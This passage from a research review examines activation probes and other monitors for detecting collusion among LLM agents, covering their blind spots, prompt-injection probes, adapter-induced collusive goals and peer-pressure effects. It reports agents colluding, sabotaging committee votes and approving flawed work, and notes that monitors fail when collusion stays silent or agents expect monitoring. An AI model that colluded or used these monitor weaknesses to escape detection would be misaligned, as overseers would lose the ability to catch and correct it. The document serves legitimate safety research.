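Even the two contrasts that list only the decision are imperfect, because nobody randomly assigned agents to join or refuse. For example, agents may refuse more often when a scheme looks especially harmful, so a probe could learn to detect the harm instead of the decision. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several contrasts give the same result.

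### Outcome leakage

An attempt counts as successful when every colluder votes for the target, so anyone can identify the successful attempts once the votes are in. Mohsin and Rahman tried the rule "flag the episode if anyone voted for the target", which uses no model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.990. The rule caught nothing before the vote. Two language models that judged the public conversation also depended on the result of the vote, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 with it to 0.67 without it.

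How well the outcome indicates collusion depends on the task. In code review, the same rule had an AUROC of 0.98 but a recall of only 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate, because honest reviewers also approve some of the flawed changes.

Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's main tier has this leak. Rose and colleagues give two accounts of when they took activations. In one, they average them over the three discussion rounds, all of which come before the vote, and in the other they take them at the final recommendation. Either way, the outcome affects which episodes count as collusion, because they kept only those in which both colluders voted for the target. The remedy is to score every attempt before the vote, whether or not it later succeeds. This changes the sample a lot, since 588 of Mohsin and Rahman's 1,000 attempts failed. Their other committee and code-review results all use this stricter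 setting.

### Detecting the brief

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own data using the published recipe. Its AUROC was 0.46 for distinguishing colluders from decliners, which is no better than guessing, and 0.60 for distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators. When used to monitor whole episodes, it caught 6% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, because many harmless agents with a private instruction scored as high as the colluders.

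They then trained a "hard-negative" probe, with decliners, honest coordinators and the other look-alikes among its negative examples. This probe produced the 86% recall reported for Peak Suspicion, and it separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00. But a decliner's prompt contains a note about refusing that a colluder's prompt lacks, so the probe could separate the two groups by detecting whether the note is missing.

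To find out, the researchers deleted the brief and the private messages and ran the model over the same public messages again. Only the agents' own writing could then differ, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in code review (to 0.75), with Qwen3-32B (0.77) and with Mistral-Small-24B, an open model from the French company Mistral (0.80). The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.75 or lower as a replication, so the code review result just qualified and the results for the other two models were slightly too high. Deleting text also gives the probe inputs unlike any in its training data, which might reduce its accuracy even if it doesn't rely on the brief.

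Results from agents who ignored the brief support the same conclusion, without anything having to be deleted. The probe flagged 59% of the collusion episodes in which the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of those in which they acted and 5% of the episodes with decliners. Among agents who were free to choose whether to collude, all of whom had the same prompt, the probe ranked joiners above refusers with an AUROC of 0.86. But the refusers still averaged 2.2 standard deviations above a normal message, compared with 4.9 for the joiners. The score therefore rises when an agent decides to join, but a large part of it comes with the prompt.

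The probe does more than match words. A classifier that counted words in the private prompts caught 49% of attempts, while the probe caught 86%. The test wordings were new to both, so the activations probably represent something about the meaning of the brief.

A quite different detector has the same weakness. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present AcMAS, which needs no examples of bad behaviour to define its score. It averages the activations of normal agents, taken at the last token and the final layer and scaled to length one, to get a prototype μ. It then scores each agent by its distance from the prototype:

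δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

An agent whose activation has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the prototype gets a score of 0.15, which exceeds the experiments' threshold of 0.12. AcMAS had reported F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 in tests on agents with misleading text in their prompts, tool results or memories. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall, and has a maximum of 1.

The code for AcMAS is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version of the detection step. It separated colluders from control agents with an AUROC of 0.93, but from decliners with only 0.57. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of control agents. The high figure for honest coordinators suggests that any unusual private instruction moves an agent away from the prototype. AcMAS was designed to find agents that an attacker had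 reached, so flagging decliners fits its purpose, but flagging honest coordinators does not.

Some of the published contrast can be detected without activations. Mohsin and Rahman fitted a classifier to only the length and number of each agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. The classifier distinguished colluders from control agents with an AUROC of 0.88, and from decliners with 0.54. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found the same thing in single agents, with probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker had planted in material the agent reads. On the standard test, position in the conversation and text lengths alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. This fell to 0.65 to 0.75 when they compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the planted text.

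### How much the transcript gives away

Much of the case for activation probes is that they outperform monitors that read the transcript. To see how much evidence the transcript contains, Mohsin and Rahman had Mistral-Small-24B label which option each message argued for. As a check, three people labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority agreed with the model on 97%. No colluder argued for the target in public before the vote in 57% of committee attempts and 52% of code review attempts.

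They then trained a classifier on every agent's public stance in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this classifier caught 5% of the committee attempts, compared with 86% for the hard-negative probe. It caught none of the silent attempts, while the probe caught 77%. The gap was smaller in code review, where the stance classifier caught 36% of all attempts.

Few silent attempts succeeded. They made up only 19% of successful attempts, which implies that about 14% of silent attempts succeeded, compared with 78% of the rest. Success depends on the colluders' own votes, so in most silent attempts at least one colluder did not vote for the target. Many of these agents may have dropped the plan rather than hidden it, in which case a probe that flags them is again detecting the brief.

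Two other methods of reading the public record beat the stance classifier, which Mohsin and Rahman describe as an upper bound on what such a reader could achieve. The stance classifier caught 5% of attempts, a classifier that counted words in the public messages caught 20%, and Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% when asked to judge the conversation. The two better methods presumably used tone, hedging or other cues that stance labels leave out. The limit therefore applies only to detection from the positions agents take, and a better reader might find more in how they argue. Even so, the probe's lead comes largely from access to a brief that the public record does not contain.

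### Signs of a decision

The free-choice episodes let researchers train a probe that can't benefit from the brief. Counting only clear cases, 674 agents joined, meaning they both agreed in private and voted for the target, and 560 refused. Mohsin and Rahman trained a "decision probe" to separate the two groups, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It also separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training data included no notes about declining. After the researchers removed the brief and private messages, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the hard-negative probe.

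These agents' contexts include the private messages in which they tell their partners whether they will take part, so the probe may be picking up an answer the agent has already written down. Its worst false alarms support this suspicion, since they were on honest coordinators, who also agree to things in private. The 0.73 is better evidence because the private messages were removed, but it may reflect what the agents said in public. It also fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only the vote as joining.

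Used as a monitor, the decision probe caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding several types of honest agents to its negative examples raised this to 45%, with an AUROC of 0.91. More examples of joining made little difference. In one comparison, the basic probe caught 10% of attempts when trained on 160 examples of joining and 14% when trained on all 674. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the signal is weak in a model of this size, or that the negative examples are still not the right ones.

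They also tested agents that had a collusive goal but no brief. They made these agents by fine-tuning an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, on replies from colluders who had acted, with the brief deleted from the context. They trained a second adapter the same way on replies from honest coordinators. In ten new scenarios, all agents received the same honest instructions and differed only in their adapters. In a pilot, agents with the collusive adapter voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents with the honest adapter never did.

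The hard-negative probe, trained only on agents with instructions, told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.93. Two classifiers that used only public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81, so the probes had detected information beyond the public text. When the researchers kept only messages from before any colluder had argued for the target, publicly or privately, the hard-negative probe still scored 0.97. The decision probe fell to 0.67, with a margin of error that includes chance level. Only 133 messages from colluders met this condition.

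A direction that responds to a goal in the weights can't be detecting only briefs. But the adapter may have picked up other habits from the colluders' replies, such as a way of arguing, and the honest adapter does not control for those. The colluders also voted openly for an option that the evidence did not support, which is closer to coordinated sabotage than to a concealed deal. The thresholds did not carry over either. At the setting meant to give 1% false alarms, the hard-negative probe flagged every collusive episode, but also 21% of episodes with the honest adapter and 28% with the unmodified model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive episodes.

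Mohsin and Rahman note that the probes in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2025) got AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on behaviour that fine-tuning had put into a model. Those probes were trained on generic examples, whereas the collusion probes were trained on the same kind of committee they were tested on. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results.

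All of this shows what the activations contain. To test whether the model uses the hard-negative probe's direction, the researchers erased it while colluders were writing. For a direction d of length one, erasing means

h ← h − (h · d)d

so that with d = (1, 0) the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Collusion then succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 35%. Erasing a random direction gave 43%. Adding the direction to decliners did not make them collude, even when the researchers added so much of it that the agents' writing broke down.

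The direction therefore contributes to collusion but can't produce it alone. These results fit a direction for "I have a private instruction to carry out" about as well as one for a plan to deceive. A test on honest coordinators could help tell the two apart. The monitor still flagged all the edited episodes when it reread them, perhaps because the brief was still in the context.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. They have not tested this interpretation directly, but it would explain why the hard-negative probe works on fine-tuned agents and flags colluders who never act. It does not fit the probe trained by the published recipe, which scores agents who have refused just as high.

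### Collusion that nobody asked for

The most relevant test for an operator would use agents that start to collude without being told to. Both research teams tried this in a setting from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), where agents review each other's work and sometimes approve work they should not. The teams' results seem to conflict.

Rose and colleagues ran the setting themselves with pairs of Qwen3-32B agents. A bug limits message length, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check its work, yet some agents approve the other's work anyway. Across 48 runs of ten rounds each, the researchers labelled 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive, meaning that at least one agent colluded. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged explicitly stated collusive reasoning in only two of the 229. Detectors trained on NARCBench's committees had AUROCs from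 0.49 to 0.73. This looks like collusion that the agents rarely state but their activations partly reveal.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to episodes that Shi and colleagues had released and got an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A classifier that counted words in the transcripts reached 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman explain that the agents in these episodes discuss the collusion openly in their channel.

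In Rose and colleagues' runs, the three statistics that depend only on probe scores performed at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 (Peak Suspicion), 0.50 (the Asymmetry Probe) and 0.51 (Deception Split). Sorted Concatenation (0.73) and Activation Alignment (0.64), which use the full activations, did better. The full activations may contain a useful signal, but an operator would have had to know in advance which of the five statistics to trust.

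The disagreement about the transcripts comes at least partly from different data and different questions. Rose and colleagues generated new runs, in which a positive case may be just a careless approval, and they say they don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or showed poor judgement. Mohsin and Rahman used released episodes, in which they report that agents say what they are doing. The text tests also differ. Claude looked for stated collusive reasoning in the agents' justifications and reflections, while the word-count classifier could use any difference in vocabulary, so it might do well even on rounds in which no agent admits to anything. Running both text tests on both sets of episodes would show how much of the disagreement remains when the data and tests are the same.

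Rose and colleagues tested a second setting, in which agents could post a solution on a shared message board after finding a request for help. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted one. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with four positive cases, even 0.74 is about one and a half standard errors above chance. In a test they call exploratory, the researchers also moved a probe from Qwen3-32B to the larger GPT-OSS-120B by cutting vectors to the same length, even though the two models don't share an activation space.

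Research on single models suggests that probes trained on instructed behaviour may work less well on uninstructed behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told when a scenario only gave it an incentive. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.92 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.98 for one trained on spontaneous cases.

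That is a much smaller loss than the fall to 0.50 in groups, so the difference between instructed and spontaneous behaviour may explain only part of that fall. Another reason may be that some "collusive" approvals involve no intention to deceive. Luikham's results still suggest training probes on choices where possible, as Mohsin and Rahman did with their decision probe.

### Controls, and a use for probes that detect instructions

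Mohsin and Rahman turn their tests into a protocol for anyone evaluating a collusion monitor.

| Control | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| Score all attempts before the outcome | The monitor relies on the result |
| Include agents who receive the instruction and decline | The monitor detects receipt of the instruction |
| Delete the instruction and score the same messages again | The monitor depends on the instruction or the note about declining |
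| Compare agents with the same prompt who decide differently | The monitor detects the prompt instead of the choice |
| Try message length, position and similar facts without a model | The contrast is too easy |
| Measure what the public record reveals | A lead over text monitors comes from access to hidden text |
| Test a goal that no prompt mentions | The monitor works only on instructed agents |
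| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with intervals and enough negative cases | A high AUROC conceals a poor alarm |
| Set thresholds on new wordings and new tasks | The real false-alarm rate exceeds the promised one |

Probes for single agents also need their recall reported. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by single agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when it allowed 1%. Thresholds also need checking on agents that expect a monitor, because warning agents about a monitor lowers recall at a fixed threshold.

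A probe that detects an instruction to collude is useful when the monitor can't see that instruction, but an operator who can read the private prompts has little use for it. Mohsin and Rahman give three examples of hidden sources of collusion: a hacked agent, an instruction slipped into an agent's input, and a goal acquired in fine-tuning. In the first two cases, an alarm about an agent that declined to collude would also be useful, because someone tried to recruit that agent.

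Better negative examples also clearly help with planted instructions, since the monitor should detect the presence of the instruction. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to their training data: the same moment of a task without the planted text, and harmless text in the same format as an attack. In applications that the probes had trained on, the median false alarm rate across six models fell from 80% to 17% on the first kind and from 98% to 11% on the second, and the probes still caught nearly all the attacks. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% when trained on the standard data.

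## Do agents' internal states become more alike as they talk?

Unlike agents told to collude, which share a goal from the start, some agents begin with opposing views and come to agree by talking. Their activations might converge as they do. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for this convergence in conversations between two copies of the same model.

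The researchers took questions with two possible answers from five datasets, covering personality traits, management decisions that weigh goals against harm, wealth-seeking, cooperation with a copy of oneself, and international opinion surveys. System prompts gave two copies of the same model opposing personas. In each of ten rounds, both copies wrote a short argument and ended with a choice, A or B. They wrote at the same time, so each responded to the other's previous message. The researchers removed the choices from the transcript, so each copy could read the other's arguments but not its choices. They ran up to 300 scenarios per dataset on each of three open models (Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) and analysed the conversations that began in disagreement.

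### A direction for agreement

For each reply, Simhi and colleagues took the activation h at the token where the model states its choice, in the layer 85% of the way through the network. The label g was +1 if the choice matched the other copy's previous choice and −1 if it didn't. With μ as the average activation, they looked for the weights w that minimise

Σ (g − (h − μ) · w)² + k‖w‖²

where the second term keeps the weights small. Scaling w to length one gives the agreement direction u, and z = (h − μ) · u measures how far an activation lies towards agreement.

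They trained only on replies from before either copy had changed its choice, so every reply was labelled +1 if its conversation began in agreement and −1 if it began in disagreement. The direction therefore separates these two kinds of conversation, and it may partly capture whatever made the copies agree at the start, such as an easy question or a persona that had no effect. Collusion probes had the same problem when colluders and honest agents differed in more than one way.

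Within single conversations, z swung widely, reversing direction in 54% to 71% of turns depending on the model and dataset. Stated choices were steadier. Copies of Ministral changed their choice an average of 2.48 times per conversation, compared with 1.25 times for Qwen and 0.26 times for Gemma.

Much of this movement looks like noise. A series of unrelated random numbers reverses direction at two thirds of its points on average, because the second of any three consecutive numbers is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or in between. Simhi and colleagues also compared the spread of z at a given turn with its spread over all turns, and got ratios of 0.90 to 0.99. Squaring these ratios shows that changes in the average z between turns account for only 2% to 19% of its variance.

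The choices can be noisy too. In one example with Ministral, both copies argue from the start for charging an hourly fee to solve world hunger, but one gives the label for working unpaid. In the next round they swap labels but keep the same arguments. Both copies changed their choice in the same round at least once in 48% of Ministral's scenarios, so some of its "disagreements" may exist only in the labels.

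### Agreement pooled across conversations

The picture is simpler when the researchers pool conversations and ask what share of pairs agree in each round. They model this as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let a be the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees in the next round, and b the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees. The share of pairs in agreement then changes according to

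p(t + 1) = (1 − a) p(t) + b (1 − p(t))

Since every pair starts in disagreement, p(0) = 0 and the solution is

p(t) = π(1 − λᵗ), with π = b/(a + b) and λ = 1 − a − b

For example, if a is 0.05 and b is 0.20 (invented values), then π is 0.8 and λ is 0.75. Under the model, 20% of pairs agree after one round, 35% after two, 61% after five and 74% after nine, levelling off at 80%.

The predicted curves differed from the observed ones by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points when assuming a constant rate of agreement and 6.3 points for a model that also used the state before last. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, behaved similarly.

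Simhi and colleagues estimated a and b from single steps rather than from the curve, so the model could have failed to match the curve. For example, if 40% of pairs always disagreed while the rest eventually agreed and never went back on it, a would be 0 and the model would wrongly predict that every pair ends in agreement. An average error of 7 points is still large enough to allow for some mixture of this kind.

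### Matching the internal reading to the curve

To get an internal curve, the researchers averaged z over all copies at each turn. They then fitted a power law to relate this average, z̄(t), to the predicted agreement:

z̄(t) ≈ α p(t)^γ + β

If γ is 1, the internal reading rises in proportion to agreement, and if γ is higher, most of the rise comes at higher levels of agreement. With α = 1.5, β = −0.25 and γ = 2, close to the values for Gemma on the survey questions, agreement of 20%, 61% and 74% would give readings of −0.19, 0.31 and 0.57.

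The R² values below are converted from the rescaled measure of fit that Simhi and colleagues report. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than a flat line at the average, and a negative value is worse than that line.

| Model | Personality traits | Opinion surveys | Management | Self-cooperation | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen | −1.3 | −3.3 | 0.5 | −7 | 0.9 |
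| Gemma | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The fit is good in six cases, middling or weak in five and worse than a flat line in four. Simhi and colleagues explain that the average reading barely changed in those four cases, so a curve could hardly improve on a flat line. This explains the low scores, but it also means that stated agreement rose in those cases without a matching change along the agreement direction. The good fits also call for some caution because each curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to only nine points. For two of Ministral's datasets, γ reached 10, the maximum the researchers allowed.

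They argue that pooling does more than average out noise and reveals a structure that single conversations lack. As a control, they shuffled the agreement labels and fitted a new direction. Ministral's average score on the rescaled measure, where 0.5 means a flat line, fell from 0.67 to 0.42, so averaging alone doesn't produce the match.

However, a direction fitted to shuffled labels has no particular reason to rise over a conversation. A power law can fit almost any steadily rising curve to another, so a stricter control would be a direction for something unrelated that also rises, such as transcript length. Two of the paper's other results suggest that the stage of the conversation matters. When the researchers fitted a separate agreement direction at each turn, the directions drifted steadily, and each was most similar to those from neighbouring turns. The power law also fitted slightly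 better (0.67 instead of 0.59 across all models) with activations from the first token of each reply, before the copy had written its argument or its choice.

Clustering the individual series produced a single rising group for most combinations of model and dataset. The rest, mostly with Gemma, split into one rising group and one that stayed near zero, so the average does not seem to hide opposite trends. The simplest explanation is that many conversations share the same weak upward trend, which is hard to see through the noise until they are pooled. For Gemma, the flat group was usually the larger one, and the average describes neither group well.

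### Does the internal change come later?

Simhi and colleagues then looked at copies that had just changed their choice to match their partner's. They compared these copies' readings with readings from conversations that had been in agreement from the start, using

Δ = 2|AUROC − 0.5|

which is 0 if the two sets overlap completely and 1 if they are fully separate. If the sets really came from the same distribution, Δ would average between 0.04 and 0.09. The actual values were higher for every model, even three turns after the change, but they fell as the conversation went on. The researchers conclude that models express agreement before their internal representations fully reflect it.

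Another explanation is that the two sets of copies have different contexts. A copy that switched to agreeing still has the earlier dispute in its context, while a copy that agreed from the start does not. The contexts become more alike as friendly messages accumulate. The reading may therefore reflect the earlier dispute as much as the copy's current position.

Qwen and Gemma also used more hedging phrases after a change of mind, which would fit lingering doubt. But the list includes phrases that announce such a change, such as "convinced me", so a higher count is not surprising. The researchers did not use steering to test causes, because steering one copy would change what the other reads.

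### Similar weights, similar text

The agreement direction covers only one respect in which agents might converge. Measures of similarity compare whole activations. For copies of one model, a researcher can use cosine similarity, as the Activation Alignment statistic does. For different models, a common choice is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), for which *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the formula

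CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's activation on a text, and the matching row of Y is the other model's activation on the same text. Every column has its mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one model's space is rotated or uniformly stretched. If each model had only one number per text, CKA would be the squared correlation. For example, over three texts, (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −2) would have a CKA of 1, while (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) would have a CKA of 0.

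Researchers typically compare static systems on the same inputs, according to *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computing CKA for 276 pairings of 23 open models on fixed texts. They then had each pair play games and write together. More similar pairs cooperated better but produced less novel writing. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar. Because the study measured similarity before the models interacted, it can't show whether conversation makes them more alike.

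As agents talk, their inputs overlap more and more. Suppose two copies of a model each have 200 tokens of private instructions, and each round adds 200 tokens to a shared transcript. The transcript makes up half of each copy's context after one round and 91% after ten. The copies' activations would probably become more similar even if neither influenced the other, just as they would if both read a transcript of two strangers talking. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with people, since synchrony between two brains may simply mean that both people are seeing or hearing the same thing (*Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact*, Scientific American).

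Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* that synchrony between language models correlates strongly with how well they perform socially. This correlation alone would not show that the models influence each other, because pairs that perform well may also write more similar messages.

### Comparing real pairs with artificial ones

One control is to pair agents from different conversations. These agents run the same model on the same task but have never talked to each other. If their internal states are as similar as those of real partners, the partners' similarity doesn't come from their conversation.

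Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, used this control on words rather than activations. Their agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, played a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to pick it from a board of 20. When people play this game repeatedly, they develop short labels with their partner, such as "the batman". The researchers compared 45 pairs of agents with 42 pairs of people from an earlier study. To build an artificial pair, they matched rounds from two real pairs by shape and approximate point in the game. They also tried to match the number of turns and whether the guess was correct.

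About one in five turns between real human partners contained an expression that both partners used. The odds of such a turn were nearly seven times higher in real human pairs than in artificial ones. For agents, the share was 98% in both real and artificial pairs. GPT-5 tended to describe each shape in the same exhaustive way whoever its partner was. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, which made some overlap almost inevitable.

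This result shows that raw overlap is poor evidence of adaptation, but the agents may still have adapted. Nearly every turn counted as overlapping, which left no room to detect a difference. A finer measure, the amount of common vocabulary per round, was modestly higher for real agent pairs in the middle of the game. The agents also had fewer chances than people to settle on labels. A game ended when an agent gave away a shape's tag, so the agents mentioned each shape 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

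Other studies do find that conversation makes agents' language more similar. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) found that two agents make increasingly similar choices of syntax as they talk. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) used copies of one model in two groups of four. In a comparison similar to the artificial-pair control, it measured the word overlap between members of the same group minus the overlap between members of different groups. In one setting where the groups talked separately, this difference rose from 0.027 in round 5 to 0.109 in round 30. When the agents worked alone, it stayed flat or fell.

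The effect may disappear once the text that produced it is gone. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) found that in a simulated technology forum, replies close together in a thread were the most alike in style. The similarity weakened over about three turns, and the agents' personas did not converge in any lasting way.

For activations, comparing real pairs with artificial ones would answer only part of the question. The agents in an artificial pair neither share a transcript nor influence each other, so if real pairs were more similar, either difference could be the reason. A silent observer could help separate these two explanations. The observer would be another copy of the model, with its own private instructions, that reads the whole conversation without taking part. If the two speakers were no more similar to each other than to the observer, the shared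 transcript would be enough to explain their similarity.

### Shared and unique activity in mice and trained agents

A study of mice offers a more detailed method, which divides each individual's activity into a part that varies with its partner's and a part that doesn't. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two mice at once while the animals interacted freely. They put one mouse's activity in a matrix X, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, and the other's in a matrix Y. After standardising each neuron, they decomposed the covariance between the two brains:

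XYᵀ = W_X D W_Yᵀ

The first columns of W_X and W_Y weight the two sets of neurons so that their weighted sums vary together as strongly as possible. Each later pair of columns does the same for the remaining shared variation, at right angles to the earlier columns. The diagonal matrix D gives how strongly each pair of sums varies together.

Some such pattern will appear even in unrelated recordings, so the researchers shifted one mouse's recording in time by 10,000 random amounts and kept only dimensions that were stronger and better correlated than those from 97.5% of the shifted versions. These dimensions form the shared subspace, and everything at right angles to it forms the unique subspace.

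The shared subspace accounted for about 30% of the variance in neurons that release GABA, which mostly inhibit other neurons, and about 5% in neurons that release glutamate, which mostly excite them. When a divider separated the mice, no shared dimensions passed the test. The average activity of mice from different pairs was not correlated above chance.

They then applied the method to artificial agents in a 10 × 10 grid. A "chaser" earned rewards for colliding with an "explorer", which earned rewards for visiting new squares. Each agent was a recurrent network with 256 units and its own weights, trained by reinforcement learning as the two played against each other. After training, the two networks had several shared dimensions. Agents trained without a reward for collisions had almost none, even when they could see each other just as well. Seeing the same things was therefore not enough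 to produce shared dimensions, although agents with no reward for collisions also had little reason to use what they saw of each other.

The researchers tested what the shared part does in the trained chasers by erasing its ten strongest dimensions from a chaser's activations at every step, before the chaser chose a move. Mohsin and Rahman used the same method to erase a single probe direction. The chasers then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed further away from it. Removing a similar amount of random variance had no significant effect.

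The chaser therefore uses these dimensions to chase. But they also carry much of its information about what the explorer is doing, and a chaser that loses track of its target will chase badly whether or not the two networks' activity is synchronised. The experiment shows that the contents of the shared subspace matter, but not whether the synchrony itself matters.

The method would need changes before it could work on language models. The chaser and explorer learned to respond to each other over 20,000 rounds of training, whereas language-model agents usually keep fixed weights during a conversation and adapt only through their context. The two networks also had separate weights, but many pairs of language-model agents are copies of the same model, which could by itself make their internal states similar.

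Language models are harder to compare in time than the mice or the grid agents. Both mice and both grid agents are active at every moment, so their recordings line up, but language models usually take turns, and a researcher has to decide which tokens to compare. Conversations are also short. The grid agents supplied up to 25 episodes of 500 steps for 256 units, while a ten-round discussion supplies ten replies per agent for thousands of activation entries. With so few points, a researcher could find directions in two unrelated agents that appear to move together, and checking the match by shifting one series in time would give only nine other alignments to compare against.

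## How does one agent change what happens inside another?

To trace influence between agents, a researcher has to change something that one agent sends and see what changes in the agent that reads it, because two agents' activations can grow alike over a conversation without showing which agent influenced the other. The most detailed experiments of this kind are about peer pressure, where a model that knows the right answer switches to a wrong one after reading that other models chose it.

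### Patching under peer pressure

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 multiple-choice questions in history, government and philosophy. Without other opinions in the prompt, the model gave the right answer to each question with a probability above 0.8. The researchers then added the opinions of four "peers" to the prompt. Other open models had written these opinions in advance, with instructions to argue for a particular answer. No agents talked to each other, so the study covers a single step of influence.

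Between zero and four of the peers argued for the same wrong answer, and the rest argued for the right one. The researchers also varied whether the opinions appeared in the user's message or in turns that the chat format marks as the model's own earlier output. They counted the model as swayed if its activation at layer 25 was closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the right one.

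When the peers' opinions appeared in the user's message, the model gave in on 13% of questions with three of the four peers wrong and 80% with all four wrong. When the opinions appeared in the model's own turns, it gave in on 6.5% with two peers wrong, 60% with three and 98% with four. Swaying the model therefore took a unanimous group when the opinions were in the user's message, but only a majority when they were in its own turns. The pattern was the same with five and six peers. A majority was also enough when the opinions were presented as the output of a tool.

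To find where in the network this happens, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran the model on the bare question and copied its activation at the last token into the run with peer opinions, one layer at a time. In the main test, three peers in the user's message all gave the wrong answer, which lowered the probability of the right one by 0.76 on average. Copying the activation recovered none of this loss at layers 10 to 12, 38% at layer 14, 87% at layer 16, and 97% from layer 18 onwards. Nearly all of the effect within these layers came from attention, as expected, since only attention can carry information from the peers' answers to the last token.

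Kumarappan and Mujoo then patched at ten layers for every combination of two framings and five numbers of wrong peers, using 400 questions for each. Wherever pressure had lowered the probability of the right answer, the restoration rose over the same layers, 14 to 18, but levelled off at different levels. When the peers' opinions were in the user's message, large restorations appeared only near unanimity, whereas a majority or even an evenly split group was enough when the opinions were in the model's own turns. They conclude that a single circuit handles both framings and that the framing sets its threshold.

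A shared layer profile can't establish this. By layer 18 of the unpressured run, the last token's activation already contains the right answer, so copying it into the pressured run overwrites whatever the peers caused. Before layer 14, the activation doesn't yet contain the answer, so later layers still draw one from a context full of wrong opinions. The rise between these layers therefore marks where the last token picks up its answer, and anything earlier in the prompt that misled the model could produce a similar curve. The heights of the curves add little evidence, because patching can restore only what pressure removed.

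Two other results show that a layer profile says little about which circuit produces an effect. Mistral-7B's rise occurred over the same layers as Llama's, although two separately trained models can at most have similar circuits. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) also found that patching had the strongest effect in the middle-to-late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but its experiment had no peers and copied activations from runs with written-out reasoning.

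Kumarappan and Mujoo's own SAE analysis suggests that the framings differ at least partly. They listed the 30 features that each framing changed most. The overlap (shared features as a fraction of all features on either list) was 0.71 between the model's own turns and tool output, but 0.45 between these two framings and the user's message. Different inputs could still feed a common later stage. A sharper test would be to find the attention heads responsible under one framing, disable them under another, and check whether the model resists pressure equally well.

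Resetting SAE features also restores much less of the right answer than the full patch does. On 50 questions, the researchers took the 100 features that pressure had changed most and reset them to their unpressured values. This cut the probability of the wrong answer by 22 percentage points but raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points. Most of the effect came from features that pressure had weakened, so they argue that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning instead of activating a dedicated circuit for agreeing. They may be right, but resetting these features did not recover most of the probability that the right answer had lost under pressure.

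### Does preference training cause it?

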